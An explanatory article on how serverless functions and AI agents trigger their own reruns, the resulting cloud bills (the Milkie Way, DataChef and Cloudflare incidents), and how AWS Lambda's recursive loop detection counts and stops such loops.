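# Runaway self-triggering loops and their costs in serverless functions and AI agents

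## How functions and agents come to start themselves

In a self-triggering loop, a program causes its own next execution, either directly or through another service. Cloud functions and AI agents are both prone to this. A cloud function is a small piece of code that a cloud provider runs whenever a certain event happens, such as a customer placing an order. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task with software tools, and it can often arrange for more work to start after it finishes. Some self-triggering loops are deliberate and useful. A loop becomes a runaway when nothing effective stops it and it continues after it is no longer useful to its owner. Cloud functions and AI agents cost money every time they run, so the usual sign of a runaway is a large bill.

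An invocation is one execution of a cloud function. A run is one execution of an agent, from its starting prompt until it stops, however many times it calls the model. A trigger is anything that starts an invocation or a run, such as a message, a file upload, a scheduled time, or another program.

### Code that runs when something happens

Lambda, the function service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), is typical of cloud functions. A developer writes a function and connects it to a trigger. AWS says more than 200 of its services can act as triggers. When the trigger fires, AWS finds a machine, runs the code and, by default, cuts off any invocation that lasts longer than 15 minutes. The industry calls this "serverless" because the customer never has to deal with the servers.

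The event that triggers the function is a short structured message about something that changed, such as a new file arriving in storage. Invocations run independently and share no memory. This lets the provider run them anywhere, but it also means that the function's own code cannot tell the thousandth invocation in a chain from the first unless something else keeps count.

AWS bills for functions by use. It charges $0.20 per million requests, plus a fee based on the function's memory multiplied by its running time, which it rounds up to the next millisecond. In one of its worked examples, a food-ordering app handles three million requests a month at 120 milliseconds each and pays $2.73. The bill is that low mostly because of a free monthly allowance, but even without the allowance the app would pay under $10. A small team with a bill like that has little reason to monitor its usage.

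Functions often pass work to each other through a queue. AWS's *Amazon SQS*, a post about the company's queue service, describes how one task adds items of work to the queue and another removes and processes them, with each task running independently.

Failures are common in such systems, so the provider retries. If a function returns an error on an event whose sender isn't waiting for a reply, Lambda by default retries twice, after one minute and then after another two, according to AWS's *How Lambda handles errors and retries with asynchronous invocation*. A function can also receive the same event more than once when nothing has failed. If a message in a queue keeps failing, it eventually moves to a dead-letter queue, where a developer can look at it. The owner chooses how many times the function may receive the message before it is moved, according to AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in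 Amazon SQS*.

Concurrency is the number of requests that a function is handling at the same moment. Lambda starts a separate copy of the function's environment for each of them and reuses a copy once it is free. AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling* walks through ten requests that arrive close together: the first five each need a new copy, four of the remaining five reuse a copy that has finished, and one needs a sixth. The general rule is

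concurrency = requests per second × average duration in seconds

so 5,000 requests a second at 200 milliseconds each need 1,000 copies. Nobody has to ask for these copies. Lambda adds them as the requests come in.

### The order that goes back into its own queue

The standard accident takes one wrong setting. Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, in *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, describe it with an order-processing system. In the intended design:

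1. A message about a new order arrives in a source queue.
2. Lambda takes the message from the queue and invokes the function with it.
3. The function updates the order and sends the result to a second queue, the destination.
4. A dead-letter queue stands by for any message that fails.

Now suppose someone enters the source queue's name where the destination's should be. The function sends its result to the source queue. Because a message arriving there triggers the function, it runs again on its own output and writes another message. In the post's sample application, a single order for a bolt is enough to start this loop.

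AWS (2023) attributes such loops to a misconfiguration or a defect in the code, and the defect can be very small. Developers often keep the names of the source and the target in two variables, and AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes giving both variables the same value as a common mistake.

The accident is hard to notice because every step works. The function receives a valid order, processes it and exits in a fraction of a second, well within the 15-minute limit. It returns no error, so Lambda has nothing to retry. The dead-letter queue stays empty too, because each pass through the loop produces a new message with no history of failure. The order never reaches the destination queue, and the first person to notice may well be a customer whose bolt hasn't arrived. Since 2023 Lambda has stopped this particular loop by default, using a method that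 needs its own section.

Functions can trigger themselves through storage buckets as well as queues. AWS's *Operating Lambda* describes a function that runs when a file arrives in a bucket and saves its output as a new file in the same bucket, which triggers it again. Cui (2019) mentions such an incident in *AWS Lambda* and notes that several people had by then made their functions trigger themselves and received sizable bills.

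### Why the bug becomes a bill

Programmers have always written infinite loops. On a single computer, the loop takes over the processor, the machine slows down or freezes, and somebody restarts it. The owner has already paid for the machine, so the loop adds almost no cost. The freeze is a nuisance, but it also limits the damage to one machine.

Serverless computing has no such limit, or at least a much higher one. In the storage example, AWS notes that Lambda and the storage service both scale automatically with traffic, so the function writes more files, the files produce more events, and the events start more copies of the function. Each service responds correctly to what looks like demand, and the customer pays for each response.

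Suppose nothing stops the wrong-queue loop, and the function uses 1 GB of memory and takes 200 milliseconds per message, with one message per invocation and no waiting time in the queue. One trapped order then causes five invocations a second, or 432,000 a day. At the prices above, that costs about $1.50 a day, which hardly anyone would notice. But each new order joins the loop and none leaves. Once a thousand orders are circulating, a thousand copies of the function run at once and cost about $1,500 a day, before any charge for the queue.

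A thousand is also AWS's default limit on concurrent invocations across all of a customer's functions in one region. When the loop reaches that limit, the cost levels off, but the owner's other functions have no capacity left. Lambda rejects their events and, if the sender isn't waiting for a response, retries them for up to six hours by default. The loop can therefore cause an outage in functions that have nothing wrong with them, as well as a bill. In this example, the loop grows only as fast as customers place orders. If each invocation wrote two messages instead of one, the loop would multiply even without new orders.

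### Agents and what they pay for

A language model takes in text and returns text, so on its own it can't look anything up or change a file. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that calls it repeatedly and acts on its replies. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the cycle. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a database query or a command line. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The program runs the tool and sends the result back in a new call to the model. The cycle repeats as long as the model's replies contain tool calls. It ends when the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as reaching the maximum reply length.

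In this basic form, the model's output determines whether another round takes place. Like a cloud function, an agent can loop because of where its output goes, but it can also loop because of what the output contains.

Providers bill for models by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of a longer one. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 at twice those prices. The billed input grows over a conversation because the model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to send the whole conversation again each time. In an example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a greeting takes 12 input tokens and the next question takes 30, because the second call also includes the greeting and its reply.

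An agent's conversation includes every tool call and result, so it gets long. Suppose a run starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, each round adds 2,000 more, and the run takes 50 calls. The last call sends 108,000 tokens. The 50 calls together send 2.95 million, which costs $11.80 on Opus 5.5 before any output. The total rises roughly with the square of the number of calls, so doubling the length of a run much more than doubles its cost.

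Providers can reduce this cost by caching text they have already processed and charging less to read it again. Anthropic's standard charge for cached text is 10% of the normal input price, or 5% on Opus 5.5, which would bring the input cost of the example down to a little over $1. Providers can also store the conversation themselves, so that the program sends only what is new. This makes requests smaller but not necessarily cheaper. OpenAI, for example, lets a program link each response to the previous one but still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

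Even with the cache, a dollar buys about 280,000 invocations of the order function above. A cloud function has to repeat an enormous number of times before anyone minds the cost, but an agent may need only a few dozen unnecessary runs.

### Three ways for an agent to repeat

Agents can repeat inside one run, by delegation, or over time. The differences matter because each form leaves a different trail.

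Within a single run, an agent repeats itself when the tool cycle just described goes round more times than it should. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide from the team behind the coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of telling the agent to raise a web page's score on an automated quality test to 90. The agent edits the page, runs the test, reads the score and edits again. Each time it tries to stop, a second model checks whether the page has met the goal and, if not, sends the agent back to work. The guide's instruction also tells the agent to stop after five tries. Without that limit, an agent working on a page that can't reach 90 could in principle go on editing for a very long time. Even then, a single program would make every call, and the conversation would contain the full history.

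Repetition by delegation occurs when a run starts other agents. Since October 2026, an agent on Anthropic's platform has been able to write a program, which the company calls a workflow, that runs many agents in phases and combines their results. Anthropic suggests it for jobs like reviewing hundreds of documents. Each new agent has its own conversation and incurs its own token charges, and many work at once, so the total can climb quickly even when each agent does a modest and sensible amount of work. If the new agents can start agents of their own, the number can multiply with each generation.

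In repetition over time, a run creates a follow-up job, which is a later run that the agent itself has scheduled, queued or set up a trigger for. For example, someone might ask Claude Code to monitor a software build. If the user doesn't specify an interval, Anthropic explains, the model sets the time of the next check after each one, between one minute and one hour later, based on the state of the build. The wait is short while the build is finishing and longer when nothing is happening. The agent therefore causes its own next check, whereas if a person tells an agent to summarize messages every morning, the clock causes each run.

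The build watcher wakes up in the same session, so it can still refer to its earlier conversation. A follow-up job may not have that history, because it can start hours later on another machine, with a prompt that the previous run wrote but no record of which run that was. This closely resembles the wrong-queue accident, since in both cases each execution finishes normally and leaves behind something that starts the next one.

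Real systems mix the three. Anthropic offers a sample instruction for an agent to check a feedback channel for bug reports every hour and keep going until it has dealt with all of them. For each bug it fixes, it has agents try three solutions in parallel while another agent judges the results. Ten bugs in an hour would mean thirty attempted fixes and ten reviews. A person set the schedule, so this is not a self-triggering loop. It would become one if an agent posted a note about its fix in the same channel and the next hourly run mistook the note for a new bug report. The agents would then be creating their own work through the chat channel instead of a queue.

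## How fast the cost grows, and what cloud incidents show

The cost of a runaway depends on how its executions multiply and on how long it runs before someone stops it. In the simplest case they don't multiply at all. Each execution starts exactly one successor, as in the wrong-queue accident with a single trapped order, and the cost grows in a straight line:

cost = price per execution × executions per hour × hours until someone stops it

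강해수's *A Durable Object I thought was idle cost me $40/mo* describes a chain like this on Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its own network. A Durable Object is a small program that stores its own data and can set an alarm to wake itself later. Each of 15 objects worked through a list of pending items and then set a new alarm for 30 seconds later, even if the list was empty. Each object woke 2,880 times a day, for a total of 43,200, and the month's bill was $40, or about three thousandths of a cent per wake-up.

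A chain this cheap can run for months before the bill bothers anyone. However, *The cloud billing risk that scares me most as a developer*, a post in the newsletter Good Tech Things, warns of a "five-figure overnight mistake" from one function that never has a second copy running. Spending $10,000 in eight hours takes about 35 cents a second. The 1 GB order function from the earlier example costs less than two thousandths of a cent a second, about 20,000 times too little. A lone function can only run up that kind of bill if each execution uses something far more expensive than the function itself. In the newsletter's example, the function keeps uploading and downloading files, while in the incidents below the expensive part is more often a database.

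### When each execution starts several more

Now suppose that each execution starts b new ones, where b is the branching factor. The first generation has one execution, the second has b, the third b², and generation g has b^(g−1). The total over g generations is

1 + b + b² + … + b^(g−1) = (b^g − 1)/(b − 1)

To get the right-hand side, multiply the sum by b, which moves every term up one place, and subtract the original sum. Everything cancels except b^g and the 1. (If b is exactly 1, the total is just g.)

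| Branching factor | Executions after 16 generations | Executions after 32 generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 1.1 | 36 | 201 |
| 2 | 65,535 | 4.3 billion |
| 3 | 21.5 million | 927 trillion |

Below a branching factor of 1, the process dies out on its own. An agent that creates a follow-up job after half of its runs will average two runs for each one that a person starts. Above 1, the process grows without limit, although at 1.1 the growth doesn't look alarming at first. The owner may not know whether a system's branching factor is above 1. For example, an agent exceeds 1 if it always creates one follow-up job and occasionally creates two.

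Puthran and colleagues explain that Lambda's loop detection drops requests once a loop has exceeded 16 invocations, which makes 16 generations a useful case. If each generation takes 200 milliseconds, the whole tree of 65,535 executions takes 3.2 seconds. It costs 23 cents with the order function and $65,535 with agent runs at a dollar each, though the agent runs would take much longer. Half of the executions fall in the last generation, so an owner who checked after eight generations would see only 255 of them, or 0.4% of the total.

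In practice, a tree of executions soon stops doubling because it reaches the concurrency limit. With a branching factor of 2, the eleventh generation has 1,024 executions, more than AWS's default limit of 1,000, and the loop gets there in about two seconds. After that, it behaves like a thousand chains running in parallel.

Exponential growth therefore matters less than it seems to. The branching factor determines how soon the loop reaches the limit. After that, the bill depends on the limit, the price of each execution and how many hours the loop runs. For the order function, that is the $1,500 a day worked out earlier. This is a lot of money for a small team, but some developers have reported much larger bills.

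### When each call costs more than the last

Both formulas assume that every execution costs the same. The calls within an agent's run don't, because each one resends the history. If the first call sends s tokens and each later call adds a more, then n calls send a total of

n × s + a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. Take the same figures as before: 10,000 tokens at the start, 2,000 more per call, and $4 per million input tokens.

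- Ten calls send 100,000 + 90,000 = 190,000 tokens, which cost $0.76.
- A hundred calls send 1,000,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.9 million tokens, which cost $43.60.

Ten times as many calls cost 57 times as much. In longer runs the squared term dominates, and the ratio approaches 100. With caching at the Opus 5.5 rate, the hundred calls cost about $3 and the ten calls less than 20 cents. The longer run still costs nearly twenty times as much because caching shrinks the squared term but doesn't remove it. The growth ends only when the conversation reaches the model's maximum input length or the program shortens the history.

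A new run with a fresh prompt also resets the history. Without caching, ten separate runs of ten calls cost $7.60 in total, against $43.60 for one run of a hundred calls. So if an agent keeps creating follow-up jobs that start from scratch, its costs grow linearly, as they did with the alarm that fired every 30 seconds. Such a loop is probably also easier to overlook than one long run.

### Milkie Way, March 2020

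The startup Milkie Way accidentally built a branching loop and received a bill of nearly $72,000 for it. Its founder describes the incident in *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*.

The company was about to launch Announce, a service for publishing public alerts, and wanted a program to collect content for it from the web. The first version ran on Google's cloud functions, which cut it off after about nine minutes. The founder sketched a workaround on a whiteboard in a couple of minutes. Each copy of the program would handle one page and send every link it found back to the same service as a new request, so no copy would run out of time and the copies would work in parallel. The team deployed this on Cloud Run, a Google service that, like Lambda, adds copies of a program as requests come in.

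The program had no stopping condition and didn't check whether it had already visited a page, so two pages that linked to each other could keep it running forever. The branching factor was the number of links on a page. With ten links per page, the sixth generation would contain 100,000 requests. Cloud Run's default settings allowed 1,000 copies with 80 requests each, or 80,000 requests at once, so the loop could have reached that limit within a few generations.

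The team had set a budget of $7 and believed that their database was on a free plan. They made a few test requests by hand and left the program running. The next day, Google emailed the founder that it had automatically moved the database project to a paid plan, that the project had gone over its budget, and that the company's card, which had a $100 limit, had been declined. The billing page showed about $5,000, then $15,000 five minutes later. After two hours the total stopped rising, just short of $72,000.

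Almost all of this came from the database, Firestore. The program had made 116 billion reads and 33 million writes. Google Cloud lists reads at $0.06 per 100,000, which gives

116,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.06 = $69,600

and matches the founder's own calculation. The writes, at $0.18 per 100,000, come to only $59. That leaves at most about $2,300 for everything else, including 16,022 hours of Cloud Run time in a single day, equivalent to about 670 copies running around the clock.

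So the loop by itself would have cost a couple of thousand dollars. The rest of the bill came from each pass reading the database about 3,500 times for every write. The founder doesn't explain that ratio, but perhaps the program searched through its stored pages on each request. At ten reads per write, the reads would have cost about $200.

The founder found that Google's billing data ran at least 24 hours behind. The database's own dashboard also lagged, and still showed 42,000 reads and writes for the month when the invoice arrived. At its peak the program made about a billion reads a minute, and at that rate 116 billion reads take just under two hours. The total on the founder's screen was therefore probably climbing because the billing system was catching up with reads from the day before. If so, shutting everything down at that point saved very little.

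Google suspended all of the company's projects that were billed to the same card, three days before the planned launch. The founder read about bankruptcy law, wrote to a dozen law firms and sent Google a long report on the incident. Google took about ten days to respond and eventually waived the bill. The founder had worked at Google for six and a half years, but says the company went through the ordinary support channels.

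The founder later calculated that a limit of two copies instead of 1,000 would have cut the cost by a factor of 500, to about $144. This assumes that the loop would have run for the same length of time, but a slower loop costs less per hour, so its owner has less reason to check on it.

### Other loops, other multipliers

DataChef's *How We Paid 14,000$ Bill to AWS and Why We Liked It!* describes a loop that ran for about two weeks in June 2021. DataChef was testing a system in which functions publish events and a rule determines which events trigger which functions. When a function finished its task, it published an event that matched its own trigger rule, so it ran again. The test system still produced the right results, so nobody noticed anything wrong.

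The loop cost roughly $900 a day. DataChef had a budget alert, but its threshold was $10 a month, and the account passed it so often that the team had stopped paying attention. They had no other alert, so they got no further warning when costs jumped in mid-June. They noticed on July 1, when the next month's alert arrived with a forecast of $23,000. The engineer then had to work out which system was responsible, because nobody had labelled the resources it used. DataChef paid the bill and now has a daily budget as well as a monthly one.

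Pudwell's *The curious case of the spiralling AWS Lambda bill* describes a function that called itself on purpose. It ran once an hour to delete empty log records, and divided the work by calling itself once for each log group in the account. Unlike the loops above, it finished every time. But the number of log groups rose from month to month, until the hourly job was making about 15,000 invocations.

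Those invocations used 176 hours of running time every hour. If each had taken the typical 3.5 seconds, the total would have been about 15 hours. But so many copies ran at once that AWS's logging service began to reject their requests. The functions waited and retried, some for more than ten minutes, and Lambda charges for waiting. At AWS's list price, the invocations themselves cost only about $2 a month, but the bill was over $900 a month. The customer, who was using the function to save money, had no budget alerts and kept paying until consultants reviewed the account.

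RetainDB, a side project with 81 users, received a $36,000 bill from Cloudflare after a runaway queue loop led to 16 billion writes to Durable Objects. The program saved each item separately instead of in batches, and it scanned a list of stored keys on every request. This account comes from a website that collects serverless accidents, and FeedBagel's *ServerlessHorrors* summarizes it briefly.

Cloudflare charges $1 per million rows written, so 16 billion writes should cost about $16,000. If both figures are right, more than half of the bill came from something other than the writes, and the scans are a likely cause. FeedBagel's summary doesn't mention how the owner noticed the problem or who paid in the end. This makes RetainDB weaker evidence than the first-hand accounts, although its bill is larger than most of theirs.

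A runaway program can be expensive even if it doesn't trigger itself. *My $5/month Cloudflare bill hit $4,868 because of an infinite loop* (Schram, 2026) describes a scheduled program that prepared historical records for a search engine. Each run was supposed to process the next batch of records, but a bug made it process the same batch every time. In four days in January 2026, it wrote about 3.5 billion rows to D1, Cloudflare's database service, at a cost of $3,434. The logs showed no errors, and Cloudflare sent no warning. A check for self-triggering would also have missed the problem, because no run caused the next one.

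Together with an earlier bug in another project, this produced an invoice of $4,586.64. Cloudflare waived it 18 days after Schram's first request. While support staff were still reviewing the case, Cloudflare's automated billing system disabled some of Schram's services over the unpaid invoice.

The price of each operation can affect the bill as much as the bug does. *Cost Observability for Cloudflare Workers* describes a job that ran every minute for six days, long after its useful work was done, because it had no stopping condition. Each run counted the rows in several large database tables as a health check. The job made 19.6 billion reads, about a sixth of Milkie Way's total, and the charge was $19.63. (Cloudflare includes the first 25 billion reads each month, so the charge makes sense only if the 19.6 billion came on top of those.) The same reads would have cost $11,760 at Firestore's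 price.

Since these incidents, all three providers have introduced some kind of spending cap. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) lists Cloud Run among the covered services, but not Firestore, which accounted for nearly all of Milkie Way's charges. Cloudflare's *Introducing Spend Management* (2026) describes optional caps that initially cover Durable Objects and Workers, its function service. AWS announced monthly limits for projects in September 2026, but Willison's *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026) notes that only some customers could use them at first.

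### The bills nobody writes about

Most of these stories are public because the bills were large. The website that published RetainDB's story asks readers to send in more like it, and competitors have their own reasons to repeat them. In the discussion thread cardmagic's *Open Source Durable Objects for Postgres*, a commenter quotes the sales pitch of a product that competes with Durable Objects. The pitch includes a developer whose alarm loop cost $34,000 in eight days, before the developer had any users. That is about $4,250 a day, roughly 3,000 times the $1.33 a day of the $40-a-month alarm loop, which ran on the same kind of service.

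Some loops cost nothing. In *Receiving an alert when a cloud function receives too many requests*, will (2019) asked other developers how to prevent a repeat of a loop that had run more than 30,000 times in two days. The function ran whenever a document changed, and it changed the document. There was no charge because the developer had not turned on billing. Many other loops that cost little or nothing may go unreported, since developers have little reason to write about one they catch early and may never notice one that costs a few cents.

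The cases therefore can't show how often functions run away, or what a typical runaway costs. The Good Tech Things post comes closest to giving a rate. It reports conversations with six senior cloud developers, four of whom had at some point asked a provider to forgive a bill after a runaway loop. Those conversations took place before Lambda could detect any loops. The sample is tiny and the question covered whole careers, but the result would be surprising if such accidents were rare among people who build these systems for a living.

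The same caution applies to who pays. Google waived Milkie Way's bill and Cloudflare waived Schram's, and the newsletter's author, who worked at Google Cloud, thought that providers often do this. But both customers prepared detailed reports and pursued the matter for days or weeks, and someone whose request failed may be less keen to publish the story. A proper estimate would need the number of functions in use, the number that ever looped and the number of bills forgiven, and only the providers can count all three.

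## How AWS Lambda detects a recursive loop

In most of the incidents above, the loop ran until somebody noticed the cost, which took at least a day and sometimes far longer. Since July 2023, Lambda has been able to stop certain loops automatically, often within seconds. AWS calls this feature recursive loop detection, and it is free and on by default. It relies on lineage, a record that each execution passes to the next to show what caused it. In Lambda, this record is mostly a number that goes up each time the same event leads back to the same function. When the number reaches about 16, Lambda does not run the function again.

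In 2019, before Lambda had loop detection, Cui and colleagues at the streaming company DAZN released tools that passed a counter from one Lambda function to the next and stopped the chain at a set length. They set the default limit to 10 because most chains of functions are short. In Cui's demonstration, a function with no stopping condition called itself, and the tools stopped it at the third invocation and blocked Lambda's retries. The tools couldn't do this for functions that read from queues, because those functions receive messages in batches and the developer would have had to check each message separately. Developers also had to install the tools, and those who didn't expect a loop had little reason to.

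### The count in the header

When AWS services pass events to one another, they can attach a trace header, a line of text that travels with the event but isn't part of its content. AWS uses these headers in X-Ray, its tool for following a request through several services. Puthran and colleagues give an example:

```
X-Amzn-Trace-Id:Root=1-645f7998-4b1e232810b0bb733dba2eab;Parent=5be88d12eefc1fc0;Sampled=1;Lineage=43e12f0f:5
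```

It has four fields:

- Root identifies the original request, and every later step keeps the same value.
- Parent identifies the piece of work that sent this particular request.
- Sampled shows whether X-Ray is keeping a detailed record. By default, it does so for the first request each second and 5% of the others.
- Lineage holds the count. The code 43e12f0f is a hash, a short string computed from the identity of a resource, which in this case is a Lambda function. The 5 is the number of times that function has run because of the same event.

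Loop detection needs only the last field. It works even if X-Ray doesn't sample the request or the customer hasn't turned tracing on. Puthran and colleagues warn developers not to rely on the field's format because it may change. AWS's current X-Ray guide already shows a three-part example, "Lineage=25:a87bd80c:1", without explaining the 25.

The message a function sends need not contain anything that links it to the event that triggered the function. The AWS SDK, the software library developers use to send requests to AWS services, makes that link by passing on the trace header. During an invocation, the trace value is stored in an environment variable, a named setting that any code in the function can read. When the function sends a request, the SDK checks that it is running inside Lambda and copies the value into the new request's header.

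The library only copies the value. Neither the Rust version of the code that AWS publishes nor the C++ version in AWS's *RecursionDetection.h* raises the count, so the counting must happen on AWS's side. This fits Puthran and colleagues' statement that Lambda increments the number. A developer who uses a recent library gets the protection without writing any code, and an ordinary bug in the function is unlikely to change the count.

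### One order, sixteen times

In the wrong-queue loop, a single order for a bolt arrives with no history, so its count starts at zero, as in the header shown in *Detect recursive loop and stop run-away AWS Lambda function* (2024). Lambda runs the function, which updates the order and mistakenly sends it back to the source queue. The library copies the trace value onto the new message, and the queue preserves it. Lambda then runs the function again on the new message, with the count one higher.

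After 16 invocations, Lambda refuses the next one and returns a RecursiveInvocationException to the event source mapping, the part of Lambda that reads the queue and passes messages to the function. If each pass takes 200 milliseconds, this happens 3.2 seconds after the order arrived. The 16 invocations together cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

The refusal is the first failure in the loop. It leaves an unprocessed message in the source queue, and AWS's normal failure handling can deal with that. According to AWS's *Why did my Lambda function retry valid Amazon SQS messages*, the queue makes any message that a function fails to process available again after a waiting period. Lambda then tries again and refuses again.

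These retries add to the receive count, which the queue keeps for each message, and not to the lineage count. Once the receive count exceeds the owner's maximum, which is 10 by default according to AWS, the queue moves the message to the dead-letter queue. If the waiting period is 30 seconds, this takes about five minutes, during which the function's code doesn't run. In *Testing AWS Lambda Recursive Loop Detection*, Jayawardana built this loop shortly after the launch. The function ran 16 times, and the message ended up in the dead-letter queue.

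If the source queue has no dead-letter queue, the message keeps coming back and Lambda keeps rejecting it. Wada tried this too in *I created a Lambda loop detection verification environment with AWS CDK*, and received an email about the loop two days after starting it. AWS also warns against letting a dead-letter queue trigger the function whose failures it collects, because the failed message would then start another loop, which Lambda would also stop.

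Functions with other triggers have no source queue to hold the refused event. A program that calls a function directly and waits for the answer receives the error. If the sender isn't waiting, Lambda puts the event in the function's own dead-letter queue or another destination for failures, if the owner has set one up.

### Batches

A function can take several messages from a queue in one invocation, and their counts may differ. Lambda uses the highest count in the batch and drops the whole batch if that count is over the limit.

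AWS doesn't say why Lambda uses the highest count, but the way the library works suggests a reason. Suppose a batch contains an order on its tenth pass and a new order. The function's environment holds only one trace value, so both orders go back to the queue with the same count. If Lambda used the new order's count, the old order would start again from zero. With new orders arriving all the time, the loop might never reach 16.

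The drawback is that healthy messages can be blocked when they share a batch with a looping one. This makes no difference in the wrong-queue accident, where every order loops anyway. But suppose a bug sends back only the orders that contain a discount code. One of those could then block nine normal orders in a batch of ten. The normal orders return to the queue and may go through later in a different batch, but each refusal adds to their receive counts, so a normal order could end up in the dead-letter queue.

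### What sixteen measures

AWS's guide gives the limit as "approximately" 16 invocations, though Wada and Jayawardana both counted exactly 16. Lambda also detects loops that pass through other functions before returning to the same one. Wada linked several functions and queues in a ring, expecting Lambda to miss the loop, but Lambda stopped it after 16 as well.

Lambda detects loops without comparing the content of events. In a test described in *AWS Lambda and S3 Just Got Smarter*, a function responded to each new file in a storage bucket by uploading another file with a random name. The function produced exactly 16 files. A check for repeated content could have missed this loop because each file had a different name.

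The refusal applies only to one chain of requests, AWS's term for the invocations that go back to the same original event. The function still runs for everything else. In the wrong-queue accident, the count starts from zero for the next order, which makes 16 passes and also goes to the dead-letter queue. A thousand orders would cost about six cents in total, instead of $1,500 a day. However, the orders still don't reach the destination queue, so the shop doesn't ship them.

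The count goes up once per generation, so it limits the depth of a loop but not the number of invocations at each depth. If a function sends two messages, the library copies the same trace value onto both, and each branch gets its own 16 passes, which allows the 65,535 executions in the earlier table. With ten links per page, as in the Milkie Way example, 16 generations would produce over a quadrillion requests, so the depth limit would have been useless. Loop detection wouldn't have stopped Pudwell's log-cleaning function either, because a single parent made nearly all of the calls and the chains were only two invocations long.

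### Services that carry the count

At launch, the feature covered direct calls between functions, the queue service SQS, and SNS, which sends one message to many recipients. It was available in 21 of AWS's regions. It didn't cover S3, AWS's file storage, although saving a function's output in its own input bucket was already a well-known way to cause a loop by accident. Wada had once caused such a loop and thought Lambda loops often came from storage. Wada's test with an S3 bucket ran 27 times in about a minute before Wada stopped it by hand.

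AWS added S3 to loop detection in October 2024, 15 months after the launch (AWS, 2024). It later added custom event buses from EventBridge, a service that sends events to functions according to rules. If the events in DataChef's two-week loop went through a custom bus, Lambda would now stop the loop after 16 passes. AWS extended detection to all commercial regions in August 2026 (AWS, 2026) and to its separate European Sovereign Cloud ten days later (AWS, 2026).

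The word "custom" doesn't cover the default bus, where AWS services report their own changes. Custom buses carry events that a customer's own programs publish. AWS's *Best practices for Amazon EventBridge event patterns* describes a loop on the default bus. A rule detects a change to a storage bucket's permissions and starts a program to correct them. The correction is also a change, so it triggers the rule again. AWS recommends writing the rule precisely enough that it doesn't match the program's own corrections.

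Lambda can recognize a loop only if every service in it supports detection (Ngai and Murari, *AWS Lambda introduces recursive loop detection APIs*). AWS names its database service, DynamoDB, as one that doesn't. Lambda therefore wouldn't catch a DynamoDB version of will's loop, in which the function changed the document that triggered it. AWS doesn't explain why DynamoDB is unsupported, but a plausible reason is that a queue stores a message together with its header, while a database stores only the new contents of a row. When the change triggers the function, there may be no record of which invocation made it.

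Lambda loses the count if any service in the loop doesn't support detection. It presumably also loses the count when a loop leaves AWS, for example through another company's website that sends a request back. Scheduled starts aren't on AWS's list either, and they are one of the main ways agents create follow-up jobs.

### Losing the count inside the function

The header can also disappear in a loop that uses only supported services if the library is too old to copy it. AWS publishes a minimum version for each programming language. The Go library, for example, began copying the header less than three months before the launch, when AWS merged *Add Recursion Detection middleware to all SDK requests* (wty-Bryant, 2023). Lambda supplies a library for some languages, including Python, but that version may be too old, and developers can package their own. A function packaged in 2021 and not updated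 since may have no protection.

The developer's own code can also interfere with detection. AWS's library doesn't change a trace header that a request already has, so a program that writes its own header without the lineage field would probably reset the count on every pass. According to AWS's X-Ray guide, an application can also remove trace headers from incoming requests to stop outside users from inserting false ones. This is reasonable at the edge of a system, but inside a loop it would erase the history that Lambda needs.

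In all of these cases, Lambda receives a series of new events with low counts, as it does in healthy traffic. The owner gets no warning that detection isn't working, but can find out by building a loop on purpose, as Wada did, preferably while ready to shut it off.

### Notices that arrive late

Lambda stops a loop within seconds, but AWS says its notices can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, and in Wada's tests they took about three. AWS posts the notices on its Health Dashboard and emails them to the account's primary and operations contacts, who may not include the developer who made the mistake. Lambda sends at most one email per function every 24 hours, so if the developer's fix fails within that time, no second email arrives.

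Suppose the shop with the wrong queue takes 200 orders an hour. By the time the email arrives, 700 orders could be in the dead-letter queue. The invocations would still cost only about four cents, so a billing alert wouldn't have helped.

The owner can get a faster warning by setting an alarm on RecursiveInvocationsDropped, a metric that Lambda publishes as soon as it refuses an invocation. Wada suggests a similar alarm for messages arriving in the dead-letter queue. That second alarm would also catch messages that fail for other reasons, but it comes a little later because the queue first has to use up its retries. Once the owner knows about the loop, the quickest response is to set the function's concurrency to zero, which stops it from running until someone has fixed the code.

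### Loops that people want

Lambda can't distinguish accidental loops from deliberate ones, so it stops both. One AWS customer used two functions to download records from another company's service, which returned one page at a time with a marker for the next. Each function fetched a page and put the new marker in the other function's queue, which triggered that function to fetch the next page, until there were no pages left. When AWS introduced loop detection, the job began to stop after the sixteenth execution.

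The customer correctly objected that neither function wrote to its own queue, but each function triggered itself through the other, and Lambda follows the whole chain. The job would have ended on its own at the last page. A developer could easily miss this problem in testing, because a test with ten pages works and the problem appears only when the real data fill more than sixteen pages.

The customer also reported that an identical copy of the system in another region kept running with its count well past 16, although the customer had never asked AWS to turn detection off. The launch list included both regions, and AWS's documents don't explain the difference. One report doesn't outweigh several tests in which the loop stopped on time, but it is a reason not to treat the limit as exact or guaranteed.

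In *Recursive Loop error stopping lambda execution*, another customer had one function start another through a queue with a short delay, and wanted this to continue until a certain time of day. Lambda also stopped this loop after 16 executions. The delay made no difference, presumably because the header stays with the message in the queue.

AWS lets customers turn detection off if they use loops deliberately. At first they could do so only for a whole account, by contacting AWS Support, so allowing one deliberate loop removed protection from every other function. Restoring protection could also be a nuisance, and one customer asked whether it was possible without upgrading to a more expensive support plan. In August 2024 AWS (2024) introduced a setting for each function. AWS extended detection to S3 seven weeks later, which without the setting would have begun to stop deliberate loops through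 storage. Ngai and Murari presented the setting partly as a way to prepare for such additions.

An owner who uses the setting loses both the automatic stop and the RecursiveInvocationsDropped metric, which Lambda no longer publishes for that function. An alarm on that metric won't go off, however long the loop gets. The owner can still set alarms for unusual numbers of invocations or high concurrency, but these don't show whether the function is triggering itself.

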